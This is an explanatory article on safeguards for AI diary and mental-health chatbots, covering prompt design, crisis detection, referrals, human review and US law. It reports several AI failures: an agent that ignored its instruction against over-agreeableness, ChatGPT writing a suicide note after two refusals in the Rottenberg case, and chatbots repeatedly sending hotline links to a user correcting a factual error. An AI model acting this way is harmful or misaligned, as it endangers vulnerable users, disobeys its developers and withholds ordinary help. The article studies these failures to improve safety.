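Most people who keep a diary with an AI system have no clinician reading it, so early protection has to come from the conversation. Developers can change what the system asks, how it replies to distress, what it brings up from earlier entries and when it stops. Much of the advice on how to do this comes from people who have not yet tested it.

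| Safeguard | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The session leads to a step the user can take | Small study with fixed prompts instead of AI |
| Concrete questions | The app asks what happened more often than why | Experiments without AI |
| Reframing | The user reads or writes another interpretation | Single sessions without control groups |
| Regulating emotion | The app acknowledges a feeling without intensifying it | Proposal, untested by its proposers |
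| Limits on reassurance | The app stops answering the same worry again and again | Proposal, untested by its proposers |
| A fixed end | The app stops asking questions at a set point | Part of one study, but not tested separately |
| Limits on old entries | The app brings back fewer past worries | Untested inference from users' preferences |

### From a regret to a plan

*Breaking Negative Cycles* tested a system for turning regrets into plans. Twenty people in Massachusetts each spent 15 days on a recurring regret or unmet wish. They recorded short voice entries when something relevant happened. Every five days, they read the transcripts, imagined what they could have done differently ("what if") and planned what to do next time ("if-then"). Someone who keeps snapping at a flatmate might write, "If he leaves dishes in the sink again, then I'll wait until after dinner to mention it."

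Half of the participants answered one open prompt for each task. The other half answered guided prompts based on the psychologist James Gross's account of how people manage emotions, with separate prompts on choosing a situation, changing it, directing attention, reinterpreting events and managing one's response.

Coping flexibility, the ability to notice that a way of coping isn't working and try another, rose in both groups, and the increase did not differ significantly between them. The guided group wrote about twice as many plans as the other group (an average of 6.5, against 3.3) and reported carrying out roughly one more plan every five days.

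The study had no untreated group, so coping flexibility might have risen anyway. Everyone made plans, so we can't tell from the results whether planning works better than only keeping a diary. Guided participants may have written more plans simply because they had more questions to answer. The analysis also seems to have treated several answers from one person as independent, because the reported statistics imply at least 40 observations per group and each group had only ten people. That makes the difference in the number of plans less certain than it looks.

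The researchers excluded people with psychiatric conditions that might interfere with taking part, and anyone with current suicidal thoughts. They also chose regrets that participants felt they had some power to change, which are the ones a plan is most likely to help with. The study did not measure rumination, and someone who broods over a permanently lost chance might get much less from the exercise.

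Participants reflected without AI, using fixed text prompts while researchers gave instructions and kept time over video calls. Some struggled to think of new alternatives after a while, so the team plans a larger study in which AI helps. A developer could program the model to prompt the user for one what-if and one if-then plan, save the plan, and follow up once after the planned date. The developer would also need to limit how many alternatives the model suggests, because a person prone to regret could spend hours going over them.

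### Asking what happened

Watkins's experiments suggest that an app should ask what happened and what comes next more often than it asks for causes and meanings. A developer could write a list of approved questions or give the model examples to adapt. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design, a GPT-4o chatbot that took 100 employees of a US technology company through 11 set questions about a stressful situation at work, none of which asked "why".

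The first seven questions covered the situation, the most troubling thought, the feeling that followed and what the person did or avoided. The last four asked the person to look at the situation differently. The researchers told the model to draft each reply, check it against the current question and revise it if necessary, so that it stayed on topic. One participant said the structure helped them reflect "without spiraling into anxiety".

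Banning the word "why" would not be enough to prevent rumination. A prompt in *Breaking Negative Cycles* asked what within the person most held them back. That question begins with "what", but a self-critical person could answer it with a list of their faults. An app could instead ask about a specific event, such as what got in the way on Tuesday.

### Finding another interpretation

In *Rewriting the Self*, GPT-4o reframed stressful experiences for 28 people, none of whom reported a current mental health diagnosis. It rewrote their accounts in the first person, as if they had written the new versions.

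Three-quarters of the participants rated their emotions as less intense after reading the rewrite, but positive feelings barely changed. There was no control group, and participants first rated their mood right after writing about something stressful, when people often feel worse, so some of the improvement could have been ordinary recovery. Participants' sense of owning the text also fell by almost two points on a five-point scale.

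Bhattacharjee and colleagues had users write their own reframes. The chatbot could acknowledge what they said and ask for details, but its instructions did not allow it to suggest a new interpretation. Average stress about the situation fell from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. This study had no control group either, and it included only people who finished the session, so anyone who left because it upset them is missing from the results. Automated ratings of the messages showed less stress towards the end of the conversation. But in its later questions the chatbot asked people to see their problems as opportunities, which would make their answers sound more positive whatever they felt.

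Neither study compared the two methods, so it is unclear whether people benefit more from writing their own reframes. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective Agency*, favour leaving interpretation to the user. Their Reflective Agency Framework has five principles for AI systems that support self-reflection:

- The user starts the reflection and decides what it means.
- The AI system adapts its help to the user's emotional and mental state.
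- It leaves room for more than one interpretation.
- It shows how it reached its suggestions.
- It supports the user's values and growth over time.

The framework draws on philosophy, a comparison of six apps and a survey of 20 people who had used at least one of them. Thirteen of the 20 disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would reflect their own thoughts. Kim and colleagues did not test whether apps that follow the principles leave people feeling better.

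As a compromise, the AI could offer two or three interpretations, clearly in its own voice, and let the user edit or reject them. *Rewriting the Self* recommends choices like these, and one participant said they would accept ideas from the AI if it didn't speak as though it were them. The study did not test these changes.

### When open questions go in circles

Leaving room for several interpretations could backfire for someone who broods. A person who has already blamed their upbringing, job and personality for a bad week may not need another explanation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how ambiguity affects vulnerable users. All 20 people in their survey thought AI prompts that expanded on their entries would be helpful, but people can like a feature that leaves them worse off in the long run.

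*InnerPond* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation that kept returning to the same points. The system represents a user's inner voices as separate AI characters. Seventeen young adults in South Korea used it to think about two possible careers. They could talk to characters such as "Myself, Fearing Uncertainty" or have two characters talk to each other.

Many participants found this helpful, and some said it was easier to look at a weakness when another voice described it. But one participant's hesitant character kept returning to the same anxieties without offering a way forward, and another participant felt drained after talking to a very negative character. The designers wanted opposing voices to coexist without one winning the argument. That may suit a career choice, but an anxious character that never changes its mind could prolong a worry.

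When a conversation between characters stalled, some participants stepped in, including one who asked the characters what they agreed on. An app could ask the same question after two similar replies, or let the user dismiss the character. Jeon and colleagues propose, but did not test, content moderation, session limits or links to human support for vulnerable users, including adolescents and people with mental health problems.

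### Comfort without amplification

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes an ethical framework for AI systems that speak in a caring way. It argues that small mistakes in a reply can have large effects when people are under emotional strain. A system should therefore regulate emotion instead of mirroring it, by acknowledging a feeling without making it stronger.

Suppose a user writes that they are terrified about tomorrow's performance review. A mirroring reply might call the fear overwhelming and ask how deep it goes. A regulating reply might say that the review is clearly worrying them, then ask what time it starts and what they want to have ready. A developer could encourage regulating replies by having a second model compare each draft's emotional intensity with that of the user's message and request a calmer version if the draft is more intense.

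A response can be calm without being cold. Xu and colleagues warn that withholding recognition can itself hurt people, particularly those whose distress comes from not being believed.

They also recommend against unlimited reassurance. An app could apply this by comparing the meaning of each question with the user's earlier ones. It would answer a question the first time. If the user asked again without adding new facts, it could point to the earlier answer and explain that repeating it would probably bring only brief relief. Someone who fears they hit a cyclist could then practise leaving the doubt alone. New information would need a new answer, because a user who asked about tiredness yesterday might have chest pain today.

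A sudden refusal could frighten someone who is already anxious. The app could avoid this by explaining the limit in advance and letting the user agree to it at a calm moment. These details are suggestions for applying the framework, which Xu and colleagues describe as normative, meaning it sets out what systems should do. They also say current systems can't reliably do everything it requires.

### When to stop and what to bring back

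An AI diary can have a fixed end, as a worksheet does, if its software ends the session after a set number of questions. Letting the model determine when to end is riskier. In MindfulDiary, the model controlled when the conversation moved to the wrap-up stage, and only about 1% of messages were from that stage.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues told participants to expect about 15 exchanges. They instructed the chatbot to end with a brief summary of the conversation and make clear that the structured part was over. Participants sent about 13 messages on average. One wanted more time for the chatbot to get to know them, while another said their problem was too simple for so many turns. Every session had a planned ending, so the study can't show whether the ending helped.

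A sensible limit would restrict how many questions the app asks, but not how much users write. The app could announce the last question in advance and then show a blank page with no further prompts. It would also have to count questions across the whole evening, or users could get around the limit by opening a new session.

An app needs a separate limit on how it uses old entries, because they can restart a worry after a session has ended. Among the apps that Kim and colleagues compared, Mindsera charts recurring topics and Rosebud draws prompts from earlier entries, whereas Wysa keeps each session separate. People in the survey valued noticing patterns, which would be harder if an app removed memory altogether. One described an "aha moment" when they saw a pattern of thought or behaviour that wasn't helping them.

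An app could keep old entries searchable but, except for plans, show them only when the user asks. It could also let users mark a subject as closed to keep it out of reminders and summaries. This design fits the principle that users should start their own reflection, but it is untested.

An app also needs memory to recognise that someone has written about the same regret for five nights. Xu and colleagues argue that a system should not turn a temporary difficulty into a permanent label. The app could follow this advice by storing "wrote about the phone call on five nights" for two weeks and never storing "user ruminates".

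### Rules that a developer can count

A model can ignore instructions about its manner without anyone noticing. The career-reflection agent's prompt warned it against being overly agreeable, yet it validated people in about half of its turns. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* found that, across two prompts, the agent followed only rules that someone could check and none of the rules about how to behave.

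Such failures are hard to spot because "overly agreeable" has no threshold. Each reply may seem kind and reasonable, so a developer who reads five conversations finds nothing wrong. The problem appears only when someone counts praise across hundreds of turns. Users are also unlikely to report that an app was too nice.

Suppose the original instruction is "Be supportive, but don't be overly agreeable." A developer could replace it with this:

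> Use at most one affirming clause per turn. An affirming clause praises the user, approves of something they did, or says that their reaction makes sense.

Under this rule, "You handled that so well, and it makes sense that you're upset" has one affirming clause too many. The app could check each draft and have the model rewrite any that break the rule. Developers would still need to regularly read a sample of conversations, because the program that counts these clauses can also make mistakes.

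Other vague instructions can be rewritten in the same way.

| Instruction about manner | Countable rule |
|---|---|
| Don't pressure the user | Ask for each decision once and accept "I'm not sure" |
| Don't encourage rumination | Ask at most one question about causes per session |
| Help the user move on | Ask no more than eight questions in an evening |
| Don't dwell on the past | Mention an old entry only if the user asks or it contains a plan |

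The numbers are starting points for testing, as no trial has shown that eight questions are safer than 12. A reply can also obey a limit on affirming clauses and still do harm. "You're right, you always ruin things" contains only one, so the app would also need a rule against endorsing sweeping judgements of the user.

The audit covered one agent with two prompts, so other models may follow instructions about manner better. It found no sign that people who received more praise ended up worse off. The case for countable rules is that developers can tell whether the model is following them. The audit did not establish whether following them reduces rumination.

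### The fifth night

Suppose someone argued with their sister on Sunday and has written about it every night since. At 11.40 on Thursday night, they write:

> I'm back on Sunday's phone call. I told her she only rings when she wants something. Who says that to their own sister? I should have just listened. I do this to everyone.

This reply could keep the regret going:

> That sounds so painful, and it makes complete sense that you can't let it go. You obviously care deeply about people. This is the fifth night you've written about it, so it must be touching something important. Why do you think you push away the people who love you?

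The reply sounds warm, but it contains two affirming clauses and treats the repetition as a sign that the user should dig deeper. Its final question assumes that the user pushes people away, although the only evidence is one remark on the phone. The user could spend hours trying to answer that question.

Another reply could help them stop for the night:

> You said something on Sunday that you regret, and it still hurts. On Tuesday you wrote that you might text her to apologise. Would you like to draft that now and look at it again in the morning, or leave it for tonight? Either is fine. I won't ask anything else this evening, but you can keep writing.

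This reply acknowledges the hurt once, without agreeing that the user treats everyone this way, and uses memory to bring back a plan. It asks for a decision only once and makes declining easy. If the user drafts the text, they could add an if-then plan: "If she hasn't replied by Saturday, then I'll ring her after lunch." The app would then have no reason to mention the call again before Saturday.

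The second reply's suggestion to text might still make the user feel worse if they have already apologised and heard nothing. The app would then need to acknowledge that the user can do nothing more tonight. Both replies are invented, so their effects on real users are unknown.

### Grief and forced cheerfulness

If the sister had died on Monday, the second reply would be cruel, because the user could no longer text her and might need to write about that phone call many times. The main objection to steering people away from painful subjects is that treating sadness as a problem to fix can silence grief or make people feel they have to be cheerful.

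Some participants in *Rewriting the Self* had this experience with milder troubles. One said the AI had smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Another couldn't visit his family because of his visa status. The AI suggested that he could find ways to stay connected, which he dismissed as "empty talk". A third found the rewrite so positive that it made their dark side seem darker. Kim and colleagues report that Wysa by default sent users with ongoing stress to a gratitude list, which could miss the cause of the stress.

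Xu and colleagues call this mistake premature resolution: offering comfort before acknowledging what the person has been through. They propose acknowledging first and advising later, if at all. An app could also ask at the start whether the user wants to make a plan, remember someone or just write. People in the survey by Kim and colleagues tended to want more structured support when they were sad or anxious, so some users would probably welcome guidance if they could choose it.

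Most of these safeguards also allow people to be sad. Concrete questions can help a bereaved person describe what their sister used to cook on Sundays, and a limit on the app's questions doesn't stop them writing for another hour. A session can also end on an unhappy thought. One employee in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at first felt overwhelmed and unsupported by coworkers, then came to consider that they might be burnt out in the role, a bleak conclusion that may be more useful than a cheerful one.

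An app can't tell grief from brooding by counting entries. Five entries in one week about a sister's death may be ordinary mourning, while five about an awkward remark may be brooding. If the app waits longer before stepping in, it will interrupt fewer mourners but miss more people who are brooding. When an entry concerns a death, the app could stop suggesting plans and keep only the limit on its own questions.

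## Do disclaimers, crisis escalation and human support protect users?

Even a carefully designed conversation can go wrong, so developers and lawmakers have added other safeguards. A disclaimer is a notice to users about what the system is or can't do. An escalation protocol is a fixed procedure for detecting risk and passing the user to crisis services or a named person. Human oversight means that a responsible person can see what is happening and act on it. Researchers have mostly tested disclaimers with imaginary chatbots and tested supervised chatbots with people who weren't in danger, so the evidence is weakest for the users who cause the most concern.

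### Warnings about what the chatbot can't do

The most encouraging result comes from *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 768 college students to read one of four descriptions of a university chatbot. One warned that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that people in severe distress should contact a professional. Another promised to protect users' data, a third did both, and the last did neither.

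Students who read only the warning rated their risk of relying too much on the chatbot at 2.66 out of 5, compared with 3.10 among those who read neither message. They were also more willing to seek professional help if they needed it (3.77 versus 3.34). Both differences are about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a warning of only a sentence or two.

However, nobody in this experiment used a chatbot. The students also read advice to contact a professional when in severe distress just before the researchers asked whether they would, so some may simply have repeated it. Someone who agrees with the advice in a survey might still not follow it when distressed.

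The warning also made students slightly more willing to use the chatbot for general support (3.48 versus 3.28), and adding the privacy promise raised this to 4.00. Zhang and colleagues count this as a benefit because they asked about appropriate use. But someone who broods with a diary app every night may not need a message that makes the app seem more trustworthy.

Other studies found weaker effects. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), disclaimers did little to reduce people's trust in advice that already seemed credible, and moving or emphasising them made no significant difference. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) had 115 people judge 15 invented exchanges about symptoms such as heartburn and chest pain. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, but the survey can't isolate these effects because the exchanges also differed in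 accuracy and tone. Accuracy had the clearest link with trust, which was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong.

Replies from a diary app often contain nothing to check, such as when the app tells someone that it makes sense to wonder whether they belong in their job. A disclaimer about possible errors gives that person no way to tell whether the reply is helping. People can notice wrong advice about chest pain, by contrast, because they know something about the subject.

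### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

Some laws require chatbots to remind users that they aren't human, partly to stop people from becoming too attached. In two randomised studies reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people had online conversations designed to build a relationship quickly. When the conversations were emotional, people felt closer to an AI than to human partners, but only if the researchers had labelled the AI as human.

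Those participants were meeting their partner for the first time, whereas someone who has written to a chatbot for three months already knows what it is. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that this knowledge doesn't prevent attachment. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that reminding isolated people that their only source of support isn't a person could make them feel more alone. They want researchers to find out when reminders help and when apps should pause them.

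The case against reminders rests on reasoning rather than an experiment, and it doesn't justify letting a chatbot pretend to be human. But it suggests that a reminder at the start of a user's relationship with a chatbot could do more good than one repeated much later.

Both kinds of message are poorly suited to slow rumination because they correct a mistaken belief, either that the chatbot is a person or that it can replace a professional, and a brooding user may hold neither belief. Suppose the person whose manager criticised their report opens the app for the ninth night and sees "I'm an AI, not a therapist." They already knew that. The message includes no reminder that they have asked the same question nine times, and unlike a limit on the app's questions, it doesn't end the session.

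A message about the user's repeated return to one event would be more relevant than a standard reminder, such as "You've written about this meeting on nine nights. Do you usually feel better or worse afterwards?" It might help some users stop, but it could also give a self-critical person something new to feel bad about. Researchers could compare the two messages by measuring users' mood the next morning.

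### Detection, reply, referral and follow-up

An escalation protocol must detect the risk, reply in a way that keeps the person willing to accept help, refer them to someone suitable and then find out whether they got help. A failure at any step can leave the person without support.

Crisis detection usually starts with what the user has just typed. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues tested Woebot, a therapy chatbot, on 160 adults for two weeks in 2023. About half used a version with a language model, and the rest used one with scripted replies. A separate program scanned everything users typed. If it found concerning language, it kept the message from reaching the language model and offered the user a list of helplines.

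The instructions for training that program defined concerning language as a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a mention of having recently done so. This is a reasonable definition of an emergency, but a user could write "What's wrong with me?" every night for a month without meeting it.

*TherapyProbe* (2026), which used simulated users to look for failures in mental health chatbots, describes a related problem that it calls crisis fatigue. After a user has mentioned distress in several sessions, the chatbot begins to treat the distress as routine, even when it is getting worse. The paper recommends adding up signs of risk across sessions and having a person review long periods of distress. In the Mirror journaling data, high-risk entries tended to follow such periods, so these measures could identify some people at risk earlier. They would also flag many people who are grieving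 or just going through a difficult few months.

A chatbot's wording can make a referral more or less persuasive. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026) proposes a way to classify what chatbots write to people who have declined a suggestion to seek help. One distinction is between warmth about contacting someone else ("Talking to them may help you feel better") and warmth about staying in the chat ("I'm happy to just keep talking"). The second reply may be a relief to read, but it gives the person another reason not to call anyone.

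Chatbots often refer users to human support by giving a phone number, which leaves the hardest part, starting the conversation, to the user. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, 17 young adults with mild to moderate symptoms imagined how AI could make it easier to talk to another person. They wanted help working out what to say, rehearsing it and deciding how to leave the conversation if it went badly. Some also wanted something to show the other person to help them understand. These are untested design ideas, but people commonly stay silent because they don't know how to begin, and these ideas address that.

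Follow-up is easy to leave out because the app has already displayed a crisis line number. Displaying the number doesn't show whether the person called, gave up while on hold or never intended to call. Asking the next day would be a start, although someone in serious trouble might not open the app again. A clinic that knows the patient can phone them. The MindfulDiary team, for example, contacted a patient who kept mentioning self-harm.

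### One alert in twelve

Even an accurate crisis detector produces mostly false alarms when few users are in danger. In a hypothetical app with 10,000 users, suppose 50 are at serious risk. If the detector catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 45 users correctly and about 500 wrongly.

The detector finds 45 of the people at risk and misses five. It also flags 5% of the other 9,950 users, which is about 498 people. The share of alerts that are right is therefore:

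45 ÷ (45 + 498) = 0.083, or about one in twelve

The result depends heavily on how common serious risk is and how often the detector is wrong about people who are safe.

| People at serious risk | Share of others wrongly flagged | Found | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 10,000 | 5% | 45 | 5 | 498 | 1 in 12 |
| 50 in 10,000 | 1% | 45 | 5 | 100 | 1 in 3 |
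| 15 in 10,000 | 5% | 13 or 14 | 1 or 2 | 499 | 1 in 38 |

The last row uses an OpenAI estimate, reported in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation in a given week that contains explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be more than 1.3 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. The estimate is based on what people typed, so it misses anyone in danger who doesn't mention it, and it may include people who are not in danger.

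Developers can rarely cut false alarms, as in the second row, without missing more people at risk. If a stricter detector wrongly flagged only 1% of safe users but caught 70% of those at risk, it would miss 15 people instead of five.

False alarms also add up when an app checks every entry. If each entry has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, someone who writes 30 entries in a month has about a 26% chance of at least one, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a person who writes about a dead parent or uses dark humour may set off the detector repeatedly, while others never do.

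Having a trained person check the alerts would help a lot. If that person dismissed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about 43 people at risk and 50 others would remain, so nearly half of the remaining alerts would be right. But someone would have to read all 543 conversations, and this review wouldn't find the five people at risk whom the detector missed.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what it sets off. Eleven false alarms for each correct alert may be acceptable if the app only asks, "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?", but they would be much harder to justify if each alert sent police to someone's home.

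In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) recommend matching the strength of the response to the situation. They also propose telling users in advance what might trigger an intervention, letting them choose beforehand how the system should respond when they are in distress, and giving them a clear way to object. They have not tested these proposals on users. A diary app could let users state their preferences by asking, on an ordinary evening, "If you write something that worries us, what would you like us to do first?"

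### When a referral feels like a rejection

Some people argue that an app that responds to every sad entry with a hotline number will drive users away. A person who writes "I miss my dad tonight" and gets a crisis number may conclude that the app can't tell sadness from danger, and may then leave out anything sad, including entries a detector should flag.

In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how people experience a chatbot's refusals, many participants found standard referrals dismissive or hard to use. One avoided 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, because it had checked their location during an earlier contact, which felt like an invasion of privacy. A clinician said people could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them" when a chatbot gives only a crisis number.

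*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can cause psychological harm, which might make physical harm more likely. This is plausible when someone has just confided something for the first time, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such harm occurs.

False alarms can also seem absurd. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, quote a Reddit user who was trying to correct a factual error when ChatGPT repeatedly sent links to a crisis hotline. The user saw this as part of a pattern of the chatbot twisting their words instead of admitting its mistake. The same person might ignore the link in a real crisis later.

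*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) studied people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. One was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep instead of calling. About 16% of respondents went to sleep after talking to the AI. The researchers consider sleep a less desirable outcome than a step towards help, but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. Many respondents were willing to accept help but wary of the human services on offer.

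Apps still have good reason to mention hotlines, because a user in danger who never sees the number loses much more than a safe user who is annoyed by it. A better compromise would be for the app to respond first to what the person wrote, ask directly about suicidal thoughts if the entry leaves any doubt, and explain why it is suggesting a particular service. People who won't call a hotline may be willing to text one or, if they distrust hotlines, to contact a relative.

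### Sophie Rottenberg

The death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, shows how a referral can fail even when human help is close by. In autumn 2024 she was looking for work after a career break, sleeping badly and feeling anxious. She moved in with her parents, who helped her find a therapist and doctors. She died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found a long record of her conversations with ChatGPT on her laptop.

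Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the ChatGPT log of almost 1,800 pages with NPR. Rottenberg had used ChatGPT mostly for help with things like recipes and job applications. But she had also used a popular prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry, and she told Harry about her suicidal thoughts. According to her mother, she never told her human therapist about them, and nobody close to her knew how bad things had become.

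When one user talked about suicide, ChatGPT did some of what an escalation protocol requires. It recognised the subject, called her brave for raising it and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help, emergency contacts and the 988 crisis line. It is unclear whether she contacted 988. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note, but wrote one when she asked a third time.

Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because so much of it was in bullet points. She also criticises the chatbot for presenting itself as a therapist without assessing the risk or questioning her daughter's harsh view of herself. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who works on suicide prevention, read the log for NPR. She would have started by asking what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day and what had happened just before them. She also thought ChatGPT should have explored why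 Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist.

The case shows that advice to see a professional can fail a person who already sees one. Rottenberg had a therapist and a supportive family, but they couldn't respond to danger they didn't know about, and ChatGPT had no way to alert them.

The case of Reiley's daughter doesn't show that ChatGPT caused her death. *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley doesn't believe it did, but thinks that without the chatbot, her daughter would have let more slip to the people around her and "might be alive today". That is possible, and it fits the survey in which many people chose AI because they didn't want to burden anyone. But some people hide suicidal thoughts even without a chatbot to confide in, and nobody can know what she would have done.

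One log also can't show how often such conversations end well. Families and journalists have reason to read these records after a death, but if someone called a friend on Harry's advice and recovered, the transcript would probably stay private. ChatGPT has also changed, and mental health experts told Chatterjee that general chatbots had become much safer in the year after Rottenberg died.

### A contact chosen in advance

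In May 2026, OpenAI added a feature called Trusted Contact to ChatGPT, which could help in a case like Rottenberg's. A user names a contact, who must agree to the role. If ChatGPT later detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the situation. If they see a serious concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message doesn't include any of the user's chat with ChatGPT.

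This design addresses two of the problems described above. Human review should remove many false alarms before they reach a friend, and the message alerts someone who can visit, phone or sit with the person. Users also choose who is contacted, which may matter to those who distrust crisis services.

Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that the contact feature was a small step in the right direction. She pointed out that people can use another account with no contact attached. If the chosen person declines, that could upset the user. Wilcox also objected that the feature leaves the responsibility with the user.

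The people who most need a trusted contact may be the least likely to name one, because they feel ashamed or think they are a burden. This may be the biggest weakness of trusted-contact features. An app could ask for a contact when the person first signs up and feels well, but some people will still have nobody they trust.

OpenAI said Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave NPR no figures on how many people use it or how often it sends a message. There is no public evidence yet on whether it helps. The feature covers only suicide and self-harm, so it would not ask a friend to check in just because someone had talked about nothing but their divorce for two months, even though that friend might be the first to notice.

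### Trials with clinicians watching

Trained staff, instead of a friend, can monitor the conversations. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested this with 125 adults who had at least mild symptoms of anxiety or depression. For two weeks, a program checked their conversations in real time for signs that they might harm themselves or others, or that someone might harm them. It sent alerts to clinicians, who reviewed each one within two hours and decided whether to phone.

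Ten people (8%) triggered an alert. Five alerts were about self-harm, two about harm to others and three about harm from others. None of the alerts led to a phone call. The self-harm alerts involved topics such as fear of dying during a panic attack or feeling like a burden, but no suicidal thoughts.

These results show that clinicians can review every alert promptly in a small study, but not that the system catches people in danger. The researchers excluded anyone who had had thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, had a serious mental illness or was in therapy. Of the 3,406 people who completed the screening, only 184 were eligible. With few or no emergencies among the participants, the system could look safe even if it would miss every emergency.

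The study found no emergencies in 125 users, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, even among similar people. On a service with 10,000 users, that would be up to 240 people. All the researchers worked for Spring Health, which developed the chatbot.

*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial that gave 19 students in Romania four weekly group counselling sessions and a chatbot to use in between. Students could share their chats with the therapist. Seventeen completed the programme, and the researchers recorded no adverse events or inappropriate replies.

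This arrangement resembles the clinical diaries described earlier, except that students chose which conversations the therapist saw. A facilitator met with the students every week and could notice if one was getting worse. But the researchers had excluded people with suicidal thoughts or a current psychological disorder. The students also sent a median of only 15 messages during the study, so they had little chance to get stuck in long, repetitive conversations.

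The Woebot trial had similar limits. Its researchers reviewed all 2,207 replies the language model generated and found none that broke their rules, such as the ban on giving medical advice. No serious adverse events occurred. But the company behind Woebot ran the trial, which excluded people who had a suicidal plan or intention or had attempted suicide in the past year.

Excluding people in acute danger is a sensible precaution in an early test, but a company then can't cite the test as evidence that its product is safe for everyone. A fairer next step would be to include people with recent suicidal thoughts in a trial with close clinical supervision and independently check how many of them the detector misses.

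### Who responds at night, and who pays?

In the Mirror data, high-risk entries were most common late at night and overnight, when most clinics are closed. Alerts sent at those hours are of little use if nobody reads them until morning.

Suppose a service with 10,000 users had the same alert rate as the Spring Health pilot, 8% of users every two weeks. Reviewers would receive about 800 alerts a fortnight, or 57 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 133 hours a fortnight, which two full-time reviewers could just about manage during office hours. But keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays or sickness. A small company with a free diary app is unlikely to pay for round-the-clock review.

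*Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 articles and found that crisis management was the most common safety concern. Some authors suggested that apps include local helplines or the contact details of trusted relatives, and one called for ethical guidelines to require human supervision. But the review also notes that commercial chatbots that offer immediate help from a professional usually charge for it. That charge would fall on people who may have turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford therapy.

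Wilcox would also like AI companies to work with 988, the public crisis line, so that a trained counsellor can join the conversation when a user mentions suicide. The user then wouldn't have to make a call and repeat everything. But this could also send a private company's false alarms to a public service. If one alert in twelve is correct, counsellors would join 11 conversations with people who weren't at serious risk for each one with someone who was. It seems fair that companies that pass on alerts should filter them first and pay for the extra counsellors.

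Human oversight also requires users to accept that a stranger may read their diary. Some will write less openly, as patients may when they know a clinician will read their entries. For a user who is not in danger, being able to write freely might matter more than being monitored.

### What the law requires

US states have started to require some of these safeguards. California passed SB 243 in 2025, and New York's law on AI companions took effect that November. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including a referral to crisis services. New York also requires companies to tell users they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California requires repeated reminders only for users the company knows are minors.

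Illinois instead barred companies in 2025 from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, but generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone.

None of the four rules was written specifically for diaries, so coverage depends on what the app does and what its maker promises.

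| Rule | When it could cover a journaling app | When it probably wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | The app replies like a person, can meet social needs and can keep up a relationship over time | It only supplies prompts or summaries |
| New York's AI companion law | It simulates a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and continuing a personal dialogue | It answers once and stops |
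| Illinois's AI therapy law | It offers therapy, or a therapist uses it to communicate with clients | It is a self-help tool that doesn't claim to provide therapy |
| FDA device rules | Its maker says it treats depression or another condition | It only claims to help people reflect or feel well |

An app like Mirror, which responds once to an entry, would probably fall outside both companion laws. An app that remembers a user's problems and asks about them every evening comes much closer to New York's definition, but a court might still have to decide whether it simulates a human relationship. A general chatbot used as a diary could also fall within these laws because it can do much more than that.

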